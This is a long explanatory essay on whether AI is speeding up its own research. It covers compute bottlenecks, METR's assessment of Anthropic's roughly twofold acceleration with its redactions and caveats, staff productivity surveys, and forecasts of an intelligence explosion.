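AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power that extra copies of an AI do not supply. The effect depends on how well research labour can take the place of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, a company will use about σ per cent more computing power per researcher. Their conditions for runaway growth with a fixed stock of computers can be written in terms of r and β:

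| Labour and computing power | σ | Condition for runaway growth |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each other easily | Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Replace each other to some extent | Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight in research above 1 |
| Needed together | Below 1 | β below 0 |

The last condition would mean that ideas get easier to find as a technology advances. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. In the middle case, if computing power has two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, r must exceed 3. An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives this two-thirds share and says it brings the returns below 1.

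To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected staff numbers, wages and computing costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, which means labour can easily replace computing power. A second model, based on the number of experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, gave −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

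The two results conflict because computing power got cheaper while models got bigger. As its price fell, the companies used much more computing power per employee, which looks like they were substituting it for researchers. But the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages, and the companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests their researchers couldn't do without it.

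The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and, lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They based this ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took only 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is no evidence that it did.

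Forethought describes several ways around a shortage of computing power. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could find mistakes before an experiment starts, pick the most informative experiments and stop the others early. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

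Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for some of this and still implies a bottleneck. Better algorithms reduce the computing power that small experiments need, but they also let a company train a more capable model on the same computers, so the experiments that matter become larger too. Learning from models a thousandth of the size would give a company a one-off, thousandfold increase in useful experiments. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to get steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing for the bottleneck directly by having a laboratory give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

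New algorithms may also be of little use without bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that estimated that the algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If many future improvements work only in models larger than anyone can yet afford to train, copies of an AI could discover them but gain little until bigger computers were available.

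Training time also limits progress, because the largest models take months to train. Forethought replies that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could cut a training run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the model. Training time would then delay an acceleration but not prevent it, unless the best results continue to need long runs.

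### Human judgement about what is new

AI research labour also needs someone to decide what it should do and whether the result is right. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a list of decisions. The AI can make the routine ones by guessing from its training what people want, but a person has to make the new ones. People also have to divide up the task, check results and correct errors. If all this human work grows in proportion to the number of decisions, a task twice as long takes twice as much human effort, however good the AI is.

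In Liang's simulations, when 30 per cent of decisions were new, people spent 0.84 units of effort per decision. A much more reliable AI that also corrected most of its own mistakes reduced this to 0.36, but a task ten times as long still took ten times the effort. The simulations add no evidence that real work scales this way, because Liang built the proportionality into the model and calls that step "essentially bookkeeping".

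According to Liang, the checking is needed because small errors accumulate. An AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, this rises to 90 per cent, so people can check much less often.

The proportionality could fail because tests or formal proofs can replace much of the human checking, and because a person can settle many small decisions with one instruction. For example, one of the mathematicians' open problems, about the matrix-multiplication exponent, takes a sentence to pose, and OpenAI's model supplied a new proof. That result also counts against Liang's view that AI doesn't speed up work at the frontier, at least where a computer or a few experts can check the work.

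An AI that learned during a task might need less and less guidance. If the chance of needing help on a decision were 1 divided by the number of decisions so far, people would settle about 7.5 of the first 1,000 decisions and only 9.8 of the first 10,000. Liang thinks this kind of learning is the most likely way for the model to fail.

Judgement is hardest to replace in work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can tell for years whether the choice was good. Even there, the calculation doesn't require people to make every decision, because a laboratory might accept worse judgement from copies of an AI system if it could pursue many more directions.

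### Physical experiments and finished products

Liang treats physical work as an additional delay. Even if an AI designed a perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years. As an illustration, if a drug takes three years to design and seven to trial, instant design would shorten the total from ten years to seven, a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

Better reasoning can still make physical experiments more productive. If it raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in five, the same trials would yield twice as many useful drugs. Combined with the shorter design time, this would make progress nearly three times as fast. Reasoning can replace more testing in some fields than in others, as is also true for computing experiments. A chemist who can calculate a reaction reliably may skip the test, but a doctor still has to wait to see whether a drug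 has side effects after five years.

Extra work on software also adds less than one might expect, even though software has fewer physical delays. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

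Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30 per cent rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36 per cent of the work. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by no more than 56 per cent. This calculation assumes that the highest figure for activity is typical and that more activity means faster work. Programmers may instead be making more small changes, or starting projects that they don't finish. Some of the extra code may also reach users later. In all these cases, coding activity is a poor measure of how fast a technology improves.

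### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, to ask whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. Their calculation goes like this:

1. They take estimates that the algorithms for training AI become three times as efficient each year, and assume that research effort also triples each year. Efficiency therefore rises in step with effort, which makes r equal to 1.
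2. Past models show that the ECI rises by about 4.5 points when effective computing power doubles. On the scale used in the calculation, one extra point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
3. With r at 1, getting 15 per cent more efficiency takes 15 per cent more research effort.
4. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive, which is enough to pay for the next point.

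One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has measured how much one point helps research productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

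That is below the threshold. In Yudkowsky's terms, k is about 0.56, so each point gained from outside would eventually lead to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, and so on. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

The threshold applies when outside inputs stay fixed. In practice, better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computers, so AI progress could accelerate even with k below 1. Much of the acceleration would then come from spending, and it would last only while money and chips were available.

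The 15 per cent figure is very sensitive to the estimate of progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold progress a year, counting all the methods that go into a model. Using that instead of threefold would cut the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. Research effort may also be growing much faster than assumed, since OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total effort were growing tenfold a year and algorithms were still improving threefold, the threshold would be about 32 per cent.

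The 9 per cent estimate is no more reliable. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because engineers reported it themselves. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only 4 per cent per point. Making engineers faster also doesn't speed up research by the same factor when the research needs computing power too. And the fourfold figure comes from a survey that accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't exactly correspond to the 16 points.

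The average could also hide a recent rise in the effect of each point. Suppose productivity rose by only 50 per cent over the first 12 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last four. Each of those four points would then have raised productivity by about 28 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

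## Measuring how much AI speeds up one laboratory

A few companies hold the records that could show whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself. Outsiders had little evidence except what those companies published about themselves until November 2026, when METR published an independent assessment of Anthropic. The AI system considered here is the whole laboratory, including models the public has never used.

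Working out how much AI speeds up a laboratory takes three steps:

1. Measure how fast the laboratory's models are improving.
2. Estimate how fast they would be improving without AI, usually from an earlier period.
3. Attribute the difference. Hiring, new training methods or extra computing power may explain some of the change since that period, and only the rest is due to AI.

Suppose a laboratory's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. If a larger staff and better data would have raised the rate to 14 without AI, then AI has made progress 20/14, or about 1.4, times as fast. Comparing 20 with 10 instead would attribute the whole doubling to AI.

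### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time equivalent staff and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic paid no fee but gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

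Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is the team's judgement, not a statistical confidence interval.

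Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. The AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although the researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, and found no evidence that any would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

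### From benchmark scores to a rate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind gives every model an ability and every question a difficulty, and picks the values that best explain which models solved which questions. In a mathematics index that Epoch AI built on this principle, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

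1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73 per cent chance.

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

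The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about how widely tasks vary in difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An index has no natural unit, so an analyst who assumes bigger gaps between the hardest tasks stretches the top of the scale, where the newest models are, and finds a larger acceleration. But 1.1 seems to be an extreme case. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that also covers AI risks, says in a podcast episode that nearly all of METR's versions gave estimates of around two.

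Anthropic's models also solve nearly every question in some of the benchmarks, which makes their ability hard to measure. In the formula, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent correct on equally difficult questions counts as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent. A few faulty questions can therefore considerably change the score of a very strong model.

Estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn as newer models entered the data. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put it at 1.5 or more, according to the newsletter thezvi, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR said its own figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The three recent unreleased models, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian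 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The case for a lasting change would have been weaker without the unreleased models.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that the faster improvement in Anthropic's models was not caused by faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train them). Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth in compute can't by itself explain why improvement sped up.

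Other causes are harder to rule out. One of Anthropic's researchers told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent. This figure is METR's own judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

AI could have had this effect by making experiments faster to program. One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Scores also began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code unsupervised for hours. But the timing is weak evidence, because METR attributes much of the early acceleration to something else. 80,000 Hours argues more convincingly that a burst of hiring, a new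 source of data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not easily explain why it has continued for a year.

If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, it made progress about 1.6 times as fast, not twice as fast. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9. Other causes supplied a fifth of that increase, or 0.18, so without AI the rate would have been 1.18 times the old one, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6.

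| Progress as a multiple of the old rate | Expected without AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.7 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

If AI caused only half of the increase, the speed-up in the second row would fall to 1.3.

These figures could also be too low. They assume that without AI and the other changes, Anthropic would have kept up its old rate, but it might have slowed down as ideas got harder to find. METR considered a clear acceleration surprising because, with diminishing returns, it should have required a notable increase in some other input. Anthropic's programmers were also already using Claude during the earlier period, so the old rate includes some help from AI.

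### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR listed what it could not discuss and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

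ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any good evidence about the causes of the acceleration. If other laboratories reason the same way, outsiders will usually get conclusions without the supporting data.

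The process had other limits. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

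The published part of METR's work is closer to an expert's opinion than to an experiment that others can repeat. Outsiders can examine the argument from benchmark scores, but they have to take most of the attribution to AI on trust. None of this suggests that METR's conclusion is wrong.

### Doubts about the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually produces a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress since then has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

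The scores alone can't easily settle the matter, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the latest year. The yearly rate may have increased to 19, or it may have increased to 14 with a one-time jump of 5 points on top. The total is the same either way, but the next year's rise would be 19 points in the first case and 14 in the second.

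Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already suggested such a jump when Mythos Preview appeared. Leaked information indicated that the model belonged to a new, larger class, so progress might slow again once computing power returned to its trend. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding about compute, because a company's total computing power can grow steadily while it puts an unusually large share into one model.

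The models that followed Mythos Preview are the best evidence against Ord's reading, since METR found that they made a lasting change of rate look more plausible. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also points out that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than benchmark scores, but Anthropic allowed it to publish only the scores. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Someone who trusts METR should give this considerable weight. For everyone else, it may help that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

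Another objection is that the estimate depends on the baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, the same figure as Ord's but for a different reason. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025 and then caught up with its rivals, or that its earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, because other companies tuned theirs more closely to the benchmarks.

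Catching up would matter a great deal for the claim that one system could outpace a community. A laboratory that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already tested, as the entrants in the nanoGPT contest did, while a laboratory at the front has to find new methods itself. Part of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could therefore be the community's contribution, though what METR could publish isn't enough to tell how much.

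Finally, Salvaggio objects that benchmarks favour the easily checked tasks for which laboratories train their models. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all dominated by programming and mathematics. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI linked the acceleration to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. A new way of training and running models can therefore speed up progress even if people do all the research, which is another reason to be careful about attributing acceleration to AI's help.

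Benchmarks can also understate progress. 80,000 Hours notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test without hard enough questions can't measure such an advance. So the doubling could be too high or too low as a measure of research in general, and METR is right to limit it to well-specified tasks.

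### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has committed to make its models much harder to steal, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had not reached this point. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

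METR read both the public report and a longer private version, which Brinsa describes as less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was literally true of that figure, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

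METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. After reading Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' report, she wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

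Part of the disagreement may arise because progress can be compared either with an earlier period or with what the company would now achieve without AI. If the indicator of 1.97 compares progress with the past, and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, research is only about 1.65 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could then be right that AI had not doubled its speed, and METR could also be right that the company was making nearly two years of progress in one. A threshold that triggers expensive precautions should specify which comparison it uses and how certain the company has to be.

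Anthropic then seems to have changed its answer. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reported that the company made the prospectus for its stock-market listing public on 26 October. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says in its latest filing for the listing that it has now crossed its threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the speed of progress at Anthropic and where the company stands against its own policy. That report will be more useful than a statement that the company has crossed its threshold if it separates AI's contribution from other factors.

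### What staff report and what they produce

Anthropic employees estimated how much AI had raised their productivity in informal Slack polls, voting by adding emoji to a message. On average, those using the best internal model in October estimated that they got about 12 times as much done as they would have without AI. They had reported about half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

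The polls and the benchmark scores can be consistent. By Amdahl's law, if half of the work behind a new model became 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, stayed the same, the whole would be about 1.85 times as fast. The extra experiments that AI makes possible may also be less valuable than the ones people chose when each took a day to prepare.

Employees may also misjudge their own gains. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when using them. Those tools are now very old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but people may still find it just as hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help. In a review of an earlier risk report by Anthropic, METR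 (2026) cited this difficulty, the small sample and the wording of the questions as reasons to give a staff survey little weight.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to the survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain by proposing a stricter way to understand such claims. AI has made Anthropic's technical employees four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance but have those employees do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's author thought it very unlikely that the company would be. People answering a poll probably have in mind the tasks they give to Claude, which are the tasks where it helps most.

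Counts of output have similar problems. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. The company also tests how much its models can speed up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody outside the company had audited these figures. Even if they are exact, they describe how well a model does one kind of task from a fixed starting point. Laboratories have already been improving their real training code for years, so the same model would speed it up much less.

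Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work from start to finish under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends on what those models classify as leading.

Claude's share of the work also does not measure how much faster research goes. Suppose Claude took over 26 per cent of the work that people used to do, and did it instantly. The remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, AI would also have to speed up much of the work that people still lead. Claude may instead lead many projects that nobody would otherwise have started. Those projects would raise the index without reducing the work people do, and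 their benefit would depend on what they find.

### Putting agents on researchers' questions

A more direct way to evaluate agents is to give them real research questions and ask specialists to judge the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The team repeated one case with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

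This fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR, that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people. Agents that can program any experiment greatly help a researcher who knows which experiments are worth running and whether the results support a conclusion. Without that judgement, agents can complete every step and still produce nothing an expert would accept.

Two cases can't show how often agents fail, and the original authors may have had firm ideas about how to answer their own questions. It would be a better test to use reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each paper. The models are also out of date, because Anthropic has since trained at least three more capable ones. But benchmark scores contain almost no information about this kind of judgement, so a few careful trials like these are more useful than another large set of gradable questions.

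### Whether other laboratories keep pace

METR assessed only Anthropic, and other AI developers may have sped up just as much. METR's estimate is lower when all developers are included, which is compatible with others having been ahead of Anthropic before October 2025 and having been improving too.

People usually describe the gap between laboratories in months. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the best models overall. But the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. Suppose the leading laboratory gains 12 points a year on some index, and a follower reaches each level four months later. The follower is then 4 points behind. If the leader starts to gain 24 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 8 points, because the leader now gains twice as much in four months.

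The follower can stay four months behind only if it also doubles its pace. The table compares a follower that does so with one that continues to gain 12 points a year.

| Months since the leader doubled its pace | Leader | Follower that stays four months behind | Follower that keeps the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| 4 | 108 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 124 | 116 | 108 |
| 24 | 148 | 140 | 120 |

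For the first four months, the two followers have identical scores because both are still repeating progress the leader made at its old speed. An observer could not yet tell whether the leader's advantage would keep growing. After a year, the slower follower is at the level the leader reached eight months earlier, but it needs another 16 months to reach the leader's current level. It could reasonably be described as either eight or 16 months behind.

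Cunningham and colleagues treat 4.5 ECI points as equivalent to a doubling of effective computing power. By that conversion, a gap of 4 points is equivalent to 1.9 times as much computing power, and a gap of 8 points to 3.4 times. A follower with enough money could close the smaller gap by buying more computers. Closing the larger gap would be much more expensive, even though the lag in months had not changed.

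The table may not show the real gap, because laboratories compare their models in public only after release. Anthropic's staff used Models 2, 3 and 4 before customers could, and its rivals may also have unreleased models. If a company keeps its best model for its own research, as Hanson's imaginary company UberTool did with its tools, the public lag could stay at four months while the true lag grew. The true lag could instead shrink if a rival kept a better model to itself.

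To keep up, followers can study or rent a leader's released models, hire its employees and read what it publishes, as David Baker's group did with AlphaFold 2. McCandlish's defence of the redactions suggests that Anthropic also expects rivals to be able to follow its work, since a roadmap would otherwise be no use to them. If the acceleration comes mainly from capable agents making more experiments possible, other laboratories can discover this themselves once they have equally capable agents.

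## Making a forecast from the evidence

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before describes the recent past of one company. People cite it in support of forecasts about quite different things:

- AI research will speed up, so laboratories will produce better models sooner.
- Software and mathematics will speed up. Copies of a model can do nearly all of this work on computers, and a computer can often check the result.
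- Technology that needs laboratories and factories will speed up. Batteries and drugs need physical tests, and then somebody has to manufacture them.

Evidence about one field can be nearly useless for another. OpenAI's matrix-multiplication proof is strong evidence about mathematics but hardly any about batteries. A forecast also needs a date, a threshold and a list of assumptions, and published forecasts differ on all three.

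### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider technology as a whole. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their decade begins soon after AI research effort matches that of all human researchers, which they expect within twenty years, and they assume that nobody agrees to slow AI down. The calculation goes like this:

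1. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.
2. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Companies can therefore run 25 times as many copies each year.
3. Once AI supplies as much research effort as people do, the total grows at roughly AI's rate.
4. The economists' research model, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, converts effort into progress. When effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 per cent. Over a century that multiplies productivity by about 3.5.
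5. Fitting the same gain into ten years takes at least a 600-fold rise in research effort.
6. In a conservative case, training runs stop growing and other trends slow down. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in the decade, which gives more than 300 years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call 25-fold growth a year 600 times faster than 4 per cent growth a year, because 2,400 per cent divided by 4 per cent is 600. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the formula depends on doublings of effort. AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles about once every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often.

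The returns to research effort in this calculation, r, are only 0.31, so the forecast doesn't depend on a self-sustaining acceleration. However, it requires AI effort to keep growing very fast for ten years after it matches the human total.

It also depends on how well thinking can replace physical work. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research, and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3. The table solves their formula for several growth rates, with physical inputs held constant in the last column. (For fivefold growth, this gives slightly less than the 300 years they report.)

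| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Years of ordinary progress in a decade, if only thinking matters | With physical inputs included |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 280 | 170 |
| Threefold | 165 | 95 |
| Twofold | 80 | 45 |

So the conclusion holds even under quite pessimistic assumptions about growth, provided that thinking can partly replace experiments. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra thinking soon adds nothing without more experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data and run simulations. They also describe a more pessimistic model, suggested by Phil Trammell, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. In that model, ten million times the effort makes technology improve by 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times the usual 1.5 per cent. But the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding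 ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once this is included.

Their forecast is for average progress across all fields. They say the average could reach a century's progress even if medicine made none, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects advanced enough. Someone who accepts the forecast can still doubt that drugs or batteries will improve much faster.

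The number of factories grows more slowly than the number of AI copies. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories could double their number in two years at full capacity, but they use only three-quarters of their capacity to build more factories. Their number therefore grows by 75% every two years, or about 16-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth could eventually be much faster, but they expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first robots.

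### METR's panel

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports forecasts of AI progress only. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on general questions. The two organizations asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would triple the pace.

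| Median probability that the pace triples | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no further assumption | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters' figure more than doubled, while the experts' barely moved. If a superforecaster gives 18 per cent with such an AI, 3 per cent without it and 8 per cent overall, that implies they see a one-in-three chance of getting the AI, though medians from a group don't combine this neatly. The experts may have expected such an AI anyway, or doubted that it would be enough. The experts gave a tripling a better than even chance only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

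A conditional forecast like this does not estimate cause and effect, a problem that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes. A world in which AI completes month-long projects by 2027 probably also has more computers and more investment, which would also speed up progress. Effective compute includes hardware spending, so a tripling could in principle happen without any help from AI, though both groups thought a big acceleration in hardware was unlikely.

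The two groups disagreed far more about the world outside AI. METR asked about extreme events such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI. The superforecasters cited physical and technical barriers and human intervention. The exact medians mean little because there were only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

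### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's transformative effects to come "on the timescale of decades", according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. They distinguish invention from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion, which gets people to use it. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the invention is a new language model, the innovation is a legal research tool that uses it, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. Workers have to learn new skills, and institutions have to change their procedures. Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, notes that by Sam Altman's account, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users were using OpenAI's reasoning models on a given day.

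The newsletter AI as Normal Technology extends the argument to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI. For example, a better model doesn't by itself make a hospital approve treatments faster.

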